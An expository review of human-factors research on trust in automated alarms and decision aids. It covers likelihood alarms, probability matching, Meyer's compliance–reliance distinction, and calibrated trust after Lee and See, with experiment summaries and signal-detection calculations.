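Sorkin's remedy was an alarm that shows how likely a signal is. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, tested one with four levels, from no alarm to an urgent one. People did a tracking task while judging whether four numbers on a display came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. Automated monitoring could improve performance on both tasks, and the graded alarms helped people divide their attention without necessarily increasing attentional load. In the formula, this four-level alarm gives the operator four values of p instead of the two an ordinary alarm gives.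 Bartlett and McCarley list several later studies in which graded alarms did better than yes/no alarms and others that found no benefit.

### Probability matching

An operator who cannot check whether an alarm is true can judge it only by its PPV. If missing a true alarm is as bad as answering a false one, the best policy is to answer every alarm when the PPV is above one half and none when it is below. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding hand-eye coordination task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75% were true. The alarms also had three degrees of urgency, marked by colour and by sounds from airliner cockpits. About 90% of the students instead answered roughly the same share of alarms as the share that were true, a pattern called probability matching, while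 only about 10% answered all or none.

Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms lowers accuracy if the person can't tell true alarms from false ones. When 75% of alarms are true, someone who answers all of them is right 75% of the time. Someone who answers a random 75% is right 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Manzey and colleagues later found much less matching. In the first of their four experiments, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant and decided whether to send containers for rework when an alarm went off. The alarm always had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40%. The base rate differed across five groups, which gave them PPVs of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The students first practised on 100 cases, with a buzzer after each mistake, and then saw the alarm's true figures.

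Average response rates rose with the PPV and, in the three lower groups, nearly matched it. But these averages combined students who responded very differently. Of the 35 students with PPVs of 0.5 or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, three answered practically all of them, and only 16 fell in between, and these tended to answer too many. Of the 21 students with PPVs of 0.7 or 0.9, 16 answered nearly every alarm.

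Bliss and colleagues classified individuals, so their result can't be an artifact of averaging. A 2003 review by Bliss, as summarised by Manzey and colleagues, suggests that the pattern depends on the circumstances. With PPVs of 0.5 to 0.75, up to 52% of people responded all-or-none when they couldn't check an alarm, but no more than 12% did when they could. Matching may also be a compromise. Manzey and colleagues suspect that some of their students were reluctant to ignore alarms altogether, and so answered some of them while keeping time for their other task.

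Under either pattern, people responded to how often the alarm was right. They did not always turn that knowledge into the best decision.

### Trust written as a probability

In this task, trust can be written as a probability q, the operator's estimate that a signal is present given what the aid has just indicated. The value of q after an alarm affects compliance, and its value during silence affects reliance. Experience with the aid changes q, and q sets the criterion. Trust should match the aid's trustworthiness, which is also a probability and, for alarms, is the PPV. Lee and See's definition of trust also requires that the person be vulnerable, and here the costs of error represent that vulnerability.

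Researchers can even run the formula backwards. Suppose our operator's criterion after an alarm turns out to be 0.7, when it should be 0. With equal costs,

q = 1 / (1 + e^(d′c)) = 1 / (1 + e^1.05) = 0.26

The operator behaves as if 26% of alarms were true, when 50% are. But if this operator considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, the same criterion implies that the operator takes only 4% of alarms to be true (q = 0.04).

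In experiments, people's criteria shift in the right direction after an alarm or silence, but by less than they should. Bartlett and McCarley point out that any strategy that makes a person tend to agree with the aid would produce such a shift. For example, someone who judged each case alone and tossed a coin whenever the aid disagreed would appear to have two criteria, even though they never adjusted their criterion.

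Asking people to act on a stated probability gives more direct evidence. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each. An aid then displayed its confidence that a target was present as 75, 50 or 25%, which matched how often one was. With clear images, the students reported a target in 77, 52 and 34% of cases. Some of this agreement would have occurred without the aid, because the students could see some of the targets. But when no target was present, they still reported one in 63, 40 and 26% of cases, which is better evidence that the aid's stated confidence affected their decisions.

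Whether the experimenters described the aid as advanced or obsolete also influenced the students' reports. With poor images and a stated confidence of 50%, students reported a target in 66% of cases with the "advanced" aid and 53% with the "obsolete" one. This could be described as a difference in q, since people may discount a figure from a source they think is poor. But q would then include the operator's opinion of the source as well as the figures they have received.

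### What the calculation takes for granted

The formulas need normal curves of equal width, but that is a convenience, and other curves would only change the arithmetic. Writing trust as a single probability that ought to match the PPV depends on assumptions about the task itself:

- Every case is either signal or noise. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, reworked the theory for events that are signals to some degree. If controllers must keep aircraft five miles apart, for example, a gap of 4.9 miles counts as a signal and one of 5.1 miles as noise, although the danger is almost the same.
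- Someone can establish the truth. Otherwise nobody can count the false alarms, and the operator has nothing to learn from. A crew that replaces a part after a warning may never find out whether it would have failed.
- The aid's error rates and the base rate stay the same for long enough to learn them. With one true alarm in 112, this could take an operator years.
- Once we know whether a signal is present, the aid's errors tell us nothing about the operator's. In practice the same misleading cases may fool both. If the operator's d′ fell from 1.5 to 0.5 among the cases that set off the alarm, the pair in the first example would make about 82 errors instead of 51.
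- The costs of misses and false alarms are known, and the operator accepts them. An employer who counts missed faults and an operator who has to walk to the far end of the plant for each false alarm may well disagree.
- The aid does not react to the operator. If it became stricter whenever the operator began to ignore it, its PPV would depend partly on the operator's own behaviour, and trust would have no fixed value to match.

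## Two responses to an alarm, compliance and reliance, 2001 to 2024

In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Joachim Meyer of Ben-Gurion University in Israel suggested that trust in a warning system has two dimensions, compliance with its alarms and reliance on its silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. One operator may answer every alarm at once and still keep checking the instruments when no alarm sounds, while another may ignore most alarms but never look at the instruments without one.

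### Meyer's prediction

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer then analysed what each response should depend on. One example was a cockpit warning of ice in the carburettor, which can make an engine fail. A compliant pilot acts when the warning comes on, and a reliant pilot does not worry about ice while the warning is off.

Meyer concluded that compliance should depend on the positive predictive value (PPV) alone, and reliance on the negative predictive value (NPV) alone. The formula for contingent criteria gives the same result, because it uses only the PPV after an alarm and only the NPV after silence.

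Suppose the aid that examined 1,000 cases starts giving false alarms in 30% of noise cases instead of 10%. Its PPV falls from 0.50 to 0.25, but its NPV falls only from 0.988 to 0.984. Its operator now has good reason to hesitate after an alarm but almost no new reason to check the instruments when the aid is silent.

If people behave this way, their trust in an alarm needs two ratings, one for when it sounds and one for when it is silent, rather than a single rating like those in the pasteuriser experiments. But people may hold one general opinion of the aid, which errors of either kind would lower. False alarms would then reduce reliance as well as compliance, and so would misses.

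### Drones, gauges and air traffic

Most early tests gave people two tasks at once. Slow responses to alarms indicated low compliance. If the other task suffered while the alarm was silent, the operator was probably watching the instruments, which indicated low reliance.

Dixon and Wickens, in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (2006), had people fly a simulated drone, search for targets and watch gauges for system failures. According to Schuler, there were ten failures, and the imperfect aids made either five false alarms or five misses, which made them 67% reliable. False alarms mainly harmed gauge monitoring, while misses mainly harmed the other tasks. False alarms also seemed to reduce reliance, but the measures were too insensitive to establish this.

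In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) repeated part of the experiment with 39 student pilots and recorded where the pilots looked. Both imperfect aids were 60% reliable. One made three false alarms and one miss, and the other made three misses and one false alarm.

| Aid | Share of time looking at the gauges in quiet periods | Delay before first look at the gauges in busy periods |
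|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 19 s after a failure |
| Perfect | 5.7% | 4.5 s after an alarm |
| Prone to false alarms | 11.3% | 16 s after an alarm |
| Prone to misses | 18.6% | 4.0 s after an alarm |

The delays fit Meyer's prediction, because pilots whose aid often missed failures still looked as promptly after an alarm as pilots with a perfect aid. The time spent looking at the gauges fits less well. Pilots whose aid often missed failures looked at them more, as expected, but pilots whose aid was prone to false alarms also looked at them about twice as much as pilots with a perfect aid. Wickens and colleagues suspected that false alarms had caused general distrust. But this aid also missed one failure in ten, so some extra looking was justified.

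Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, removed that ambiguity in an experiment that appeared in a journal the following year. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to work out whether its value had left a permitted range, which changed on every trial. Some students had no aid and others had a perfect one. The two imperfect aids each made only one kind of error over 80 trials:

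| Aid | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 0 | 32 | 8 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 32 | 0 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

The students knew which kind of error to expect. Those whose aid was prone to misses took 0.37 seconds to respond to a true alarm, about the same as with a perfect aid (0.41 seconds), so misses did not reduce compliance. Those whose aid was prone to false alarms took 1.69 seconds. They eventually agreed with 93% of the true alarms, but the delay suggests that they read the gauge first.

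The aid prone to false alarms never missed a failure, so its users could have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. But in the seconds before any failure or alarm, their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for users of the aid prone to misses and roughly 100 to 130 for people with a perfect aid or no aid. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms had reduced reliance as well as compliance.

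The frequency and timing of the alarms allow another explanation for the poor tracking. The aid prone to false alarms sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. Students who expected an alarm and knew they would then have to check a difficult gauge had some reason to read it in advance. Dixon and colleagues considered this but pointed out that these students responded to alarms more slowly than the other groups, when a preview should have made them faster. The students may still have previewed the gauge and then checked it again, so the poor tracking is not clear proof that they distrusted the aid when it was silent.

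A cockpit experiment from the same laboratory seems at first to contradict this one. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a tracking task while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would pass too close. Twelve pilots had an aid that made equal numbers of misses and false alarms, and another twelve had one that made four times as many false alarms as misses. The second group tracked better and was far better at identifying conflicts, with a d′ of 3.38 against 1.89.

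The aids differed from each other much less than the ones Dixon and colleagues used. Judging by the published counts, the extra false alarms lowered the PPV only from 0.78 to about 0.7, while the NPV rose from about 0.7 to more than 0.8. On Meyer's account, pilots should have complied slightly less and relied more, and the better tracking is consistent with greater reliance. However, the design changed both predictive values at once, so it cannot show whether the PPV also affects reliance or the NPV also affects compliance.

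Wickens and Colcombe said they could not fully explain the large gain in d′, since the aids were almost equally sensitive. Slower responses may have given some pilots more time to see how a conflict developed. The comparison also involved separate groups of pilots in two experiments. Wickens and Colcombe advised against extending the result to aids with many more false alarms, whose PPV may be well below 0.5.

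### Measuring the criterion directly

Response times and tracking scores measure compliance and reliance only indirectly. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task* (2012), Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler measured both as changes in the operator's criterion, c. They also used aids that made both false alarms and misses, because in earlier experiments one of the predictive values had often been 1.

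Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of nine digits, a task modelled on luggage screening. Half the images contained a 3. Each image appeared for two seconds, and the students clicked "threat" or "no threat", gaining ten points for a correct answer and losing ten for a wrong one. They worked through 40 images alone, 100 with an aid, then another 40 alone and 100 with the aid. The aid showed a red cue for a threat or a green cue for no threat before each image. After each answer, the students learned whether they had been right.

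Wiczorek and colleagues defined the two responses as

compliance = c(no aid) − c(red cue)

reliance = c(green cue) − c(no aid)

A value of zero means the cue did not shift the person's criterion. A positive value means the person was more willing to report a threat after a red cue, or less willing to report one after a green cue.

Each student worked with one of four aids. Two had a PPV of 0.90 and an NPV of either 0.75 or 0.95. The other two had an NPV of 0.90 and a PPV of either 0.75 or 0.95. This let the experimenters vary the predictive value that should be irrelevant to a response while holding the relevant one constant.

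Compliance was above zero in both groups with a PPV of 0.90, and the NPV made no significant difference. Reliance, however, varied with the PPV. Students whose aid had a PPV of 0.95 relied on its green cues, but those whose aid had a PPV of 0.75 did not rely on them at all, although the green cues were correct 90% of the time for both groups.

With threats in half the images and equal penalties, the best criterion without an aid is 0. For someone with a d′ of 1, about what the students achieved in their first block, the best criterion after a green cue is ln(0.90/0.10)/1, or 2.2. Reliance should therefore have been about 2.2 whatever the PPV, but it was roughly zero when the PPV was 0.75.

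The students also paid too little attention to the cues overall:

| Aid's predictive values | d′ from always following the cue | Students' d′ without the aid (blocks 1 and 3) | Students' d′ with the aid (blocks 2 and 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 0.75, the other 0.90 | 1.93 | 0.98 and 1.41 | 1.64 and 1.46 |
| One 0.95, the other 0.90 | 3.03 | 0.88 and 1.18 | 2.05 and 2.39 |

They would have done better to ignore the images and copy the cue every time. By the second half of the session, the weaker aids gave no significant benefit.

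*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014), the journal version, added response times and the students' confidence ratings. Response times showed the same asymmetry as the criteria, in that the PPV affected reliance but the NPV did not affect compliance. The confidence ratings did not show this asymmetry, since neither the effect of the PPV on reliance nor that of the NPV on compliance was significant. Meyer and colleagues described compliance and reliance as separate but related forms of trust.

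Each comparison from 2012 was between two groups of only 15 students. That was enough to detect the large effect of PPV on reliance, but a small effect of NPV on compliance could easily have gone undetected.

### When operators can check

Many operators can look at the evidence before they accept or reject what the aid indicates. This cross-checking complicates both of Meyer's responses, because an operator who checks every alarm is neither following the aid nor ignoring it.

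In the first of the four chemical-plant experiments by Manzey and colleagues, students could not check the alarms. Schuler describes the other three. When students could look at the evidence, they ignored far fewer alarms, which reduced the cry-wolf effect. The effect remained smaller when checking took more effort, but students began ignoring alarms again when their other task became more demanding. Operators may therefore investigate unreliable alarms instead of ignoring them if they have the time and means to check.

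Cross-checking also makes agreement a poor measure of trust. Someone who trusts neither of two aids and checks everything will still agree more often with the more accurate one, because it is right more often. In a meta-analysis, Schuler therefore separated "blind" compliance and reliance, in which the operator follows the aid without checking, from cross-checking and from agreement of unknown origin. The analysis pooled 22 studies, published between 1996 and 2021, in which people used an imperfect yes/no aid while doing another task. The table shows how many percentage points each response changed when the relevant predictive value rose by ten points.

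| Response | To alarms, as PPV rises | To silence, as NPV rises |
|---|---|---|
| Following the aid without checking | +7.4 | +8.9 |
| Checking the evidence | −5.2 | −9.0 |

The slopes for blind compliance (0.74) and blind reliance (0.89) do not differ significantly. Cross-checking seemed more sensitive to NPV than to PPV, but the difference was marginal (p = 0.08) and the data came from three articles on alarms and two on silence. Schuler also estimated that people switch from mostly checking to mostly following at a PPV of about 70% for alarms and an NPV of about 60% for silence.

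These results support the part of Meyer's prediction that links each response to its own predictive value. They do not test the claim of independence, because the analysis did not examine whether PPV affects reliance or NPV affects compliance. Schuler's own experiment, which is more relevant, used five versions of an aid, with 25 people using each. Participants received feedback after every trial, and they adapted their responses to alarms and to silence separately, in line with the PPV and the NPV.

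### Does trust produce the response?

So far, compliance and reliance have served as signs of trust, but an error by the aid could change behaviour without changing trust. Chancey, Bliss and colleagues examined this possibility in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (2017) using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. If false alarms reduce compliance by reducing trust, they should lower people's trust ratings, and lower ratings should go with lower compliance even among people who experienced the same number of false alarms.

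Chancey and colleagues had 88 people do a simulated flight task while responding to a signalling system that was either 90% or 60% reliable. For some people, the system's errors were mostly false alarms, and for others they were mostly misses. The researchers also placed people in a high-risk or a low-risk group. They expected trust to matter only when the operator faces a noticeable choice and when depending on the system carries some risk.

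As Meyer predicted, false alarms affected only compliance and misses affected only reliance. Trust mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance, but the evidence favoured no mediation for the effect of misses on reliance. This fits the idea that trust plays a role only when operators notice they have a choice, since an alarm forces them to choose, while they can let silence pass without deciding anything.

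When Chancey and colleagues analysed the components of trust separately, they found that, in the high-risk group only, beliefs about the system's purpose mediated the effect on compliance and beliefs about how it worked mediated an effect on reliance. Trust may therefore play some part in reliance when risk is high. They concluded that compliance and reliance do not reflect two types of trust.

As in most mediation studies, the experimenters controlled the errors but not the trust, so the analysis shows only a correlation between trust and compliance. People who noticed themselves ignoring alarms may have rated their trust lower as a result.

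Some behaviour towards alarms may be explainable without trust. Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, in *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (2014), had 60 students operate a simulated mining drill while an aid sounded a tone whenever it detected that a cart in a hidden window was full. The aid had four versions, all with a d′ of about 2.3, ranging from few alarms with many misses to many alarms with few misses. The students answered about 97% of alarms in every version, and they did not look at the cart unprompted more often when the aid missed more.

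A computer model of the task produced similar behaviour by learning from rewards. Whenever it found a full cart, it became more likely to repeat the choice that had led there, whether that was waiting for an alarm or looking unprompted. It had no variable for trust and no explicit memory of the aid's errors, yet it accounted for 98% of the variance in looks after an alarm and 79% in unprompted looks. But there was little for trust to explain in this experiment. The students lost a few points at most by looking at the cart and earned 100 for a full one, so answering nearly every alarm made sense whatever they thought of the aid. Zuniga and colleagues suspected that the small penalty for checking was the main reason for the result.

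### Why false alarms can reduce reliance

Half of Meyer's claim of independence held in every experiment that tested it, and the other half did not.

| Experiment | Did misses reduce compliance? | Did false alarms reduce reliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Dixon and Wickens | No | Perhaps |
| Wickens and colleagues | No | Partly |
| Dixon and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Wiczorek and colleagues | No | Yes |
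| Chancey and colleagues | No | No |

One explanation is that false alarms are more noticeable than misses. An operator who checks an alarm finds out at once that it is false, but may learn of a missed signal much later or never. Frequent false alarms may give the impression that the whole system is bad. The students in the mining experiment were not told about the aid's misses, which may be why they did not react to them. But Wiczorek and colleagues showed a cue on every trial and gave feedback after every answer, so both kinds of error were equally visible, and the asymmetry still appeared. Salience can explain the asymmetry only if people pay closer attention to red cues than to green ones when both are on the screen.

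The number of interruptions could also matter, since an aid prone to false alarms keeps drawing attention away from the other task. That might explain the poor tracking in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, but it cannot explain the results of Wiczorek and colleagues, whose student participants had no other task.

Wiczorek and colleagues proposed instead that people are more afraid of causing a miss than a false alarm. Relying on the aid's silence risks a miss, so people may stop relying on it as soon as they have any doubt about the aid, whether misses or false alarms raised that doubt. Complying with an alarm carries no risk of a miss. In this experiment participants lost ten points for either error, so the greater fear of misses would have had to come from something else, perhaps the word "threat" on the button.

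As support, Wiczorek and colleagues cited a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey, which Schuler describes in more detail. Lowering the PPV from 90 to 70% reduced blind compliance by about a quarter, and lowering the NPV from 98 to 93% reduced blind reliance by the same amount. The reaction to misses may look much stronger only because the changes are measured in percentage points. The share of wrong alarms tripled, from 10 to 30%, and the share of wrong silences rose three and a half times, from 2 to 7%. The best criterion depends on the logarithm of the odds, ln[PPV/(1 − PPV)] for alarms and ln[NPV/(1 − NPV)] for silence. These fall by 1.35 and 1.31, so an ideal operator would react almost equally to the two changes. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for a special fear of misses.

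Fear of misses still fits the pattern better than salience or interruption, because it explains why reliance is fragile while compliance is not. A good test would make false alarms a worse error than misses. If fear of misses is the cause, the asymmetry should shrink or reverse.

The same pattern bears on whether people have one trust or two. If every error lowered a single trust equally, misses should have reduced compliance. Dixon and colleagues warned, however, that their results could not rule out a single process. Misses might lower trust only slightly, and compliance might change only when trust falls a long way. The results of Chancey and colleagues are harder to reconcile with a single process, because each kind of error affected a different response. But their mediation analysis suggests a single trust that strongly affects what people do after an alarm and has much less to do with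 what they do during silence.

### False alarms that make sense

Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, showed that drivers distinguish between false alarms, which all the experiments above treated as interchangeable. In their simulator, 64 drivers met 17 events in a city street, such as a parked car moving into their lane. Five required them to brake or steer to avoid a collision, and the other twelve resolved themselves. One group had an accurate collision warning, which sounded only for the five dangerous events, and another had no warning.

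The remaining two groups had systems that also sounded twelve times when there was no need to act. In one system, each of these unnecessary alarms coincided with one of the harmless events, so a driver could see what had set it off. In the other, the false alarms came 100 metres before or after the event and seemed random. In each system, five of the 17 alarms were necessary, a PPV of 0.29.

Drivers rated their trust on a five-point scale, with averages of 3.8 for the system with understandable alarms, 3.3 for the accurate system and 2.5 for the system with random alarms. They braked for 82% of the understandable alarms but only 35% of the random ones. This difference is partly a response to the traffic, since drivers may also brake for a harmless event without an alarm. Their later behaviour is more informative. When a true alarm sounded for one of the four dangerous events that developed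 gradually, drivers who had experienced understandable alarms braked more often than those with the accurate system. Drivers who had experienced random alarms slowed down less and swerved more. In the final emergency, which developed very quickly, the groups did not differ significantly.

The four-outcome table classifies both kinds of unnecessary alarm as false alarms, so it gives no reason to expect different levels of trust. Lees and Lee proposed also asking whether an alarm is useful to the driver, whether the driver can understand what triggered it, and whether the designer intended it for that situation. Understandable alarms were not useful to the driver but met the other two criteria. They may have raised trust by showing drivers how the system worked.

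A defender of signal detection theory could reply that the two systems differed in more than how understandable they were. A car drifting into the lane is a mild hazard, so fuzzy signal detection theory can count an alarm for it as partly correct. That would explain some of the difference, but applying the theory would still require a measure of how dangerous each event seemed to the driver, which the designer's count of hits and false alarms does not include.

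The experiment was also small, and each drive lasted only about 27 minutes. Drivers who get unnecessary alarms every day may eventually find even the understandable ones annoying. The random alarms always came shortly before or after an event, so some drivers may have found a pattern in them, which would have made the two systems seem more alike than intended.

Lees and Lee recommended that designers remove inexplicable alarms before understandable ones. They warned that a more complex algorithm might reduce false alarms overall but leave a higher proportion that drivers could not explain, and so reduce drivers' trust in the system.

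## Matching trust to what the machine can do, 1997 to 2024

A driver who trusts a collision warning too little may ignore a true alarm, and one who trusts it too much may stop watching the road. Designers therefore can't assume that more trust is better. In 1987 Bonnie Muir proposed calibrated trust as the goal. *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019) describes this as trust that exactly matches what the system can do.

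### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley named the two ways dependence on automation can go wrong. Misuse means depending on it too much, so that people monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse means neglecting or underusing it. They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without considering how this will affect the people who work with it. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

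Lee and See give an example of each kind of failure by operators. When an automatic navigation system on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. In paper mills that Shoshana Zuboff described in a 1988 book, some operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of their benefit, partly because computers had taken people away from the evidence they were used to. One operator told Zuboff that the sound of a boiler and the colour of its fire used to show how well it was running, and that working without them felt uncomfortable.

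After an accident, misuse of automation looks more obvious than it is. People who only monitor automation detect almost all of its failures, but they detect fewer when it is highly reliable and they also have other tasks. Lee and See report that this was also true of experienced pilots and of rare faults. These people may trust the automation too much. But Moray pointed out in 2003 that it can be best to look only occasionally at equipment that seldom fails, because looking takes time and attention. An operator who does this will sometimes miss a failure without having misused the automation.

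### Trust plotted against capability

Misuse and disuse are behaviors. In 2004 Lee and See related them to trust with a graph that plots the person's trust on the vertical axis against the automation's capability on the horizontal axis. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, where it equals capability. Above the diagonal is overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and below it is distrust, which may lead to disuse.

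They added two further properties of appropriate trust. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the machine or a particular moment. If a luggage scanner detects guns well and explosives badly, an operator whose trust has high functional specificity would trust it more for guns than for explosives, while one with low functional specificity would trust it equally for both.

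Temporal specificity is how quickly trust follows changes in capability, including those caused by the situation, such as bad weather. The pasteuriser experiments give a rough measure of it. In John Lee and Moray's equation, the influence of an old trust rating halved about every seven minutes. If the automation's capability changes faster than that, trust will often be out of date.

### Right on average and wrong in each case

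To see why resolution matters, suppose a scanner's accuracy depends on how cluttered a bag is, and five kinds of bag are equally common. Two operators each estimate the probability that the scanner is right.

| Kind of bag | Scanner is right | Operator A's estimate | Operator B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very cluttered | 50% | 68% | 40% |
| Cluttered | 60% | 69% | 50% |
| Average | 70% | 70% | 60% |
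| Tidy | 80% | 71% | 70% |
| Nearly empty | 90% | 72% | 80% |
| Mean | 70% | 70% | 60% |

A's estimates rise by only four points while the scanner's accuracy rises by 40, yet a researcher who compared only the means would conclude that A is perfectly calibrated and B is distrustful.

Suppose that each operator, without help, judges 75% of bags of every kind correctly, and follows the scanner only when they think it is more accurate than that. A never follows it and is right 75% of the time. B follows it for nearly empty bags and is right 78% of the time. Following it for tidy bags as well would be the best policy and would give 79%. B does better than A despite underestimating the scanner's accuracy on every kind of bag. B's error is also easier to correct, since a trainer could tell B to add ten points to each estimate, whereas A needs to learn which bags are difficult for the scanner.

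### What operators need to know

Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into three kinds. Performance is what the automation does, including its record so far. Process is how it works, and purpose is why its designers built it. For the luggage scanner, these might be its past hits and false alarms, its method of looking for dense objects, and its purpose of finding guns.

People can use one kind of information to infer another. An operator who knows that the scanner looks for dense objects might expect it to miss a plastic weapon, even if it has never missed one. If what people infer conflicts with what they see, they are likely to trust the machine less. Trust also tends to be fragile when it rests on a single kind of information.

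These distinctions help explain why faith came first in Muir and Moray's experiments. Lee and See point out that the operators had read a description of the automation's purpose before they saw much of its performance. They conclude that trust develops in no fixed order and depends on which information people get first.

Information can also affect trust with little calculation. Lee and See distinguish an analytic route, in which people reason from evidence, from an analogical one, in which they rely on rules, reputation or the category something belongs to. Both contribute to an affective, or emotional, response, which Lee and See consider the main influence on behaviour. In one experiment they cite, gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted the cry-wolf effect. In another, a formal photograph of the author made an article seem more trustworthy, and an informal one made it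 seem less so.

The detection formulas express trust as a probability, so they capture only the analytic route. Lee and See's theory is much wider than the version that reduces trust to an estimate of reliability. They thought analytic accounts were useful for working out how much people ought to trust, but that such accounts probably overstated people's capacity to calculate and understated the role of emotion.

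### A rating is not a probability

Lee and See's graph places trust and capability on comparable scales. In experiments, however, people usually rate their trust by marking a line, while capability is expressed as a probability. A mark at 70 out of 100 does not mean that the person expects the machine to be right 70% of the time.

A detection aid also has several capabilities. In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) had 60 students use two versions of an imperfect threat detector and asked them to rate their trust from 0 to 100. The table shows the average ratings in the group that saw the detector's predictive values.

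| | Less sensitive detector (d′ = 1.5) | More sensitive detector (d′ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating | 53 | 72 |
| PPV (alarms that were correct) | 54% | 78% |
| All responses that were correct | 74% | 90% |
| NPV (silences that were correct) | 92% | 97% |

These ratings look well calibrated when compared with the PPV, but they show clear distrust when compared with the share of all responses that were correct, and severe distrust when compared with the NPV. Researchers cannot tell from the ratings which comparison is right. However, trust rose when the detector improved, so they can use ratings to study whether trust follows capability, even if they cannot establish whether it is too high or too low.

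Asking people how often the machine is right would solve the problem of scale, but it would measure a belief, and in Lee and See's theory beliefs are only one of the things that shape trust.

Sheridan (2019), in *Extending Three Existing Models to Analysis of Trust in Automation*, proposed adapting three existing models to measure trust quantitatively. One can apply signal detection theory by treating the operator as a detector of good advice. Accepting correct advice is then a hit, accepting wrong advice is a false alarm (misuse), and rejecting correct advice is a miss (disuse). Suppose one operator accepts 80% of correct advice and 40% of wrong advice, while another accepts 95% and 75%. Their sensitivities (d′) are similar, at 1.09 and 0.97, but their criteria differ, at −0.29 and −1.16. The second operator is about as good at telling good advice from bad but much more willing to accept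 both. A trust rating would probably combine sensitivity and criterion.

Another model comes from research on how well people estimate statistical quantities. If an operator rates many pieces of advice as 80% likely to be correct, about 80% of them should be correct. This puts trust and capability on the same scale, but it requires many judgements from each person and a way to check them.

The last comes from control engineering, where a controller may contain an internal model that predicts how a process will behave. If the predictions are good enough, the controller can act on them without waiting for feedback, which engineers call open-loop control. An operator who lets automation run unchecked is doing something similar, and this is more justified the smaller the gap between what the operator expects and what happens. Sheridan offered the models for future experiments and designs, so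 their value as measures of trust depends on how they perform there.

### Giving operators better information

A likelihood alarm of the kind Sorkin proposed should improve resolution because it shows the operator which alerts deserve more trust. In 2014 researchers in Berlin compared one with an ordinary alarm in a study of 60 people, who checked containers in a simulated chemical plant while ordering supplies. Both systems had the same sensitivity, and each gave 68 alerts in 100 cases. The likelihood system divided its alerts into 16 red alarms, of which 14 were true, and 52 amber warnings, which were much less likely to be true.

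Half of the participants could not check the containers. Among them, users of the ordinary system acted on about two-thirds of its alarms. Users of the likelihood system acted on 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the warnings, and made fewer wrong decisions. Among the participants who could check, users of the ordinary system checked 92% of its alarms. Users of the likelihood system checked the warnings just as often, but they checked only 37% of the red alarms and acted on the rest at once.

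The likelihood system's users also completed more orders and rated their trust higher, although the sensor was no better. The system's extra information made it more useful, so the higher ratings do not necessarily show overtrust. But the ratings did not always follow behaviour. When people could check, trust in the likelihood system fell slightly over the session, while trust in the ordinary system rose. Checking was quick and removed all doubt, which is seldom true in a real plant.

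Designers who keep an ordinary alarm can still tell operators how accurate it is, but they must choose which figure to give. Du and colleagues compared three options. Students in their experiment used a joystick to keep a drifting circle in the centre of one display, and could switch to another to look for a person in photographs from drones. A detector called out "Danger" when it recognised someone. One group saw the detector's predictive values, another saw the share of all its responses that were correct, and the third saw its hit and correct-rejection rates. The students did not know the base rate, which was 30%, so the third group would have had to estimate it and apply Bayes' theorem to work out how likely an alarm was to be correct.

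| Figures on display | Silences accepted without checking | Total score per trial (maximum 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 84% and 91% | 10.97 and 12.22 |
| Share of all responses correct | 47% and 80% | 10.58 and 12.15 |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 38% and 60% | 9.93 and 11.38 |

In each pair, the first number is for the less sensitive detector. The group shown hit and correct-rejection rates scored significantly lower than the other two, mainly because they kept leaving the tracking task to check when the detector was silent. The other two groups' total scores did not differ significantly, so the simplest figure worked nearly as well as the predictive values. The type of figure did not significantly affect how often people accepted alarms without checking. Some students said they found the tracking boring and preferred looking at the photographs.

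Du and colleagues judged reliance against the NPV. By that standard, an operator should check 8% of silences when 92% are correct, which is probability matching again. Because the operator cannot tell which silences are wrong, checking a random 8% would find only 8% of the missed threats. Under the experiment's scoring rules, a check during silence could gain at most 0.4 points on average, because the less sensitive detector had missed a threat in only one silent trial in 13 and finding it was worth no more than five points. A check probably lost more tracking points than that, so the best policy was to leave almost every silence unchecked. The group with the predictive values still came closest to this policy.

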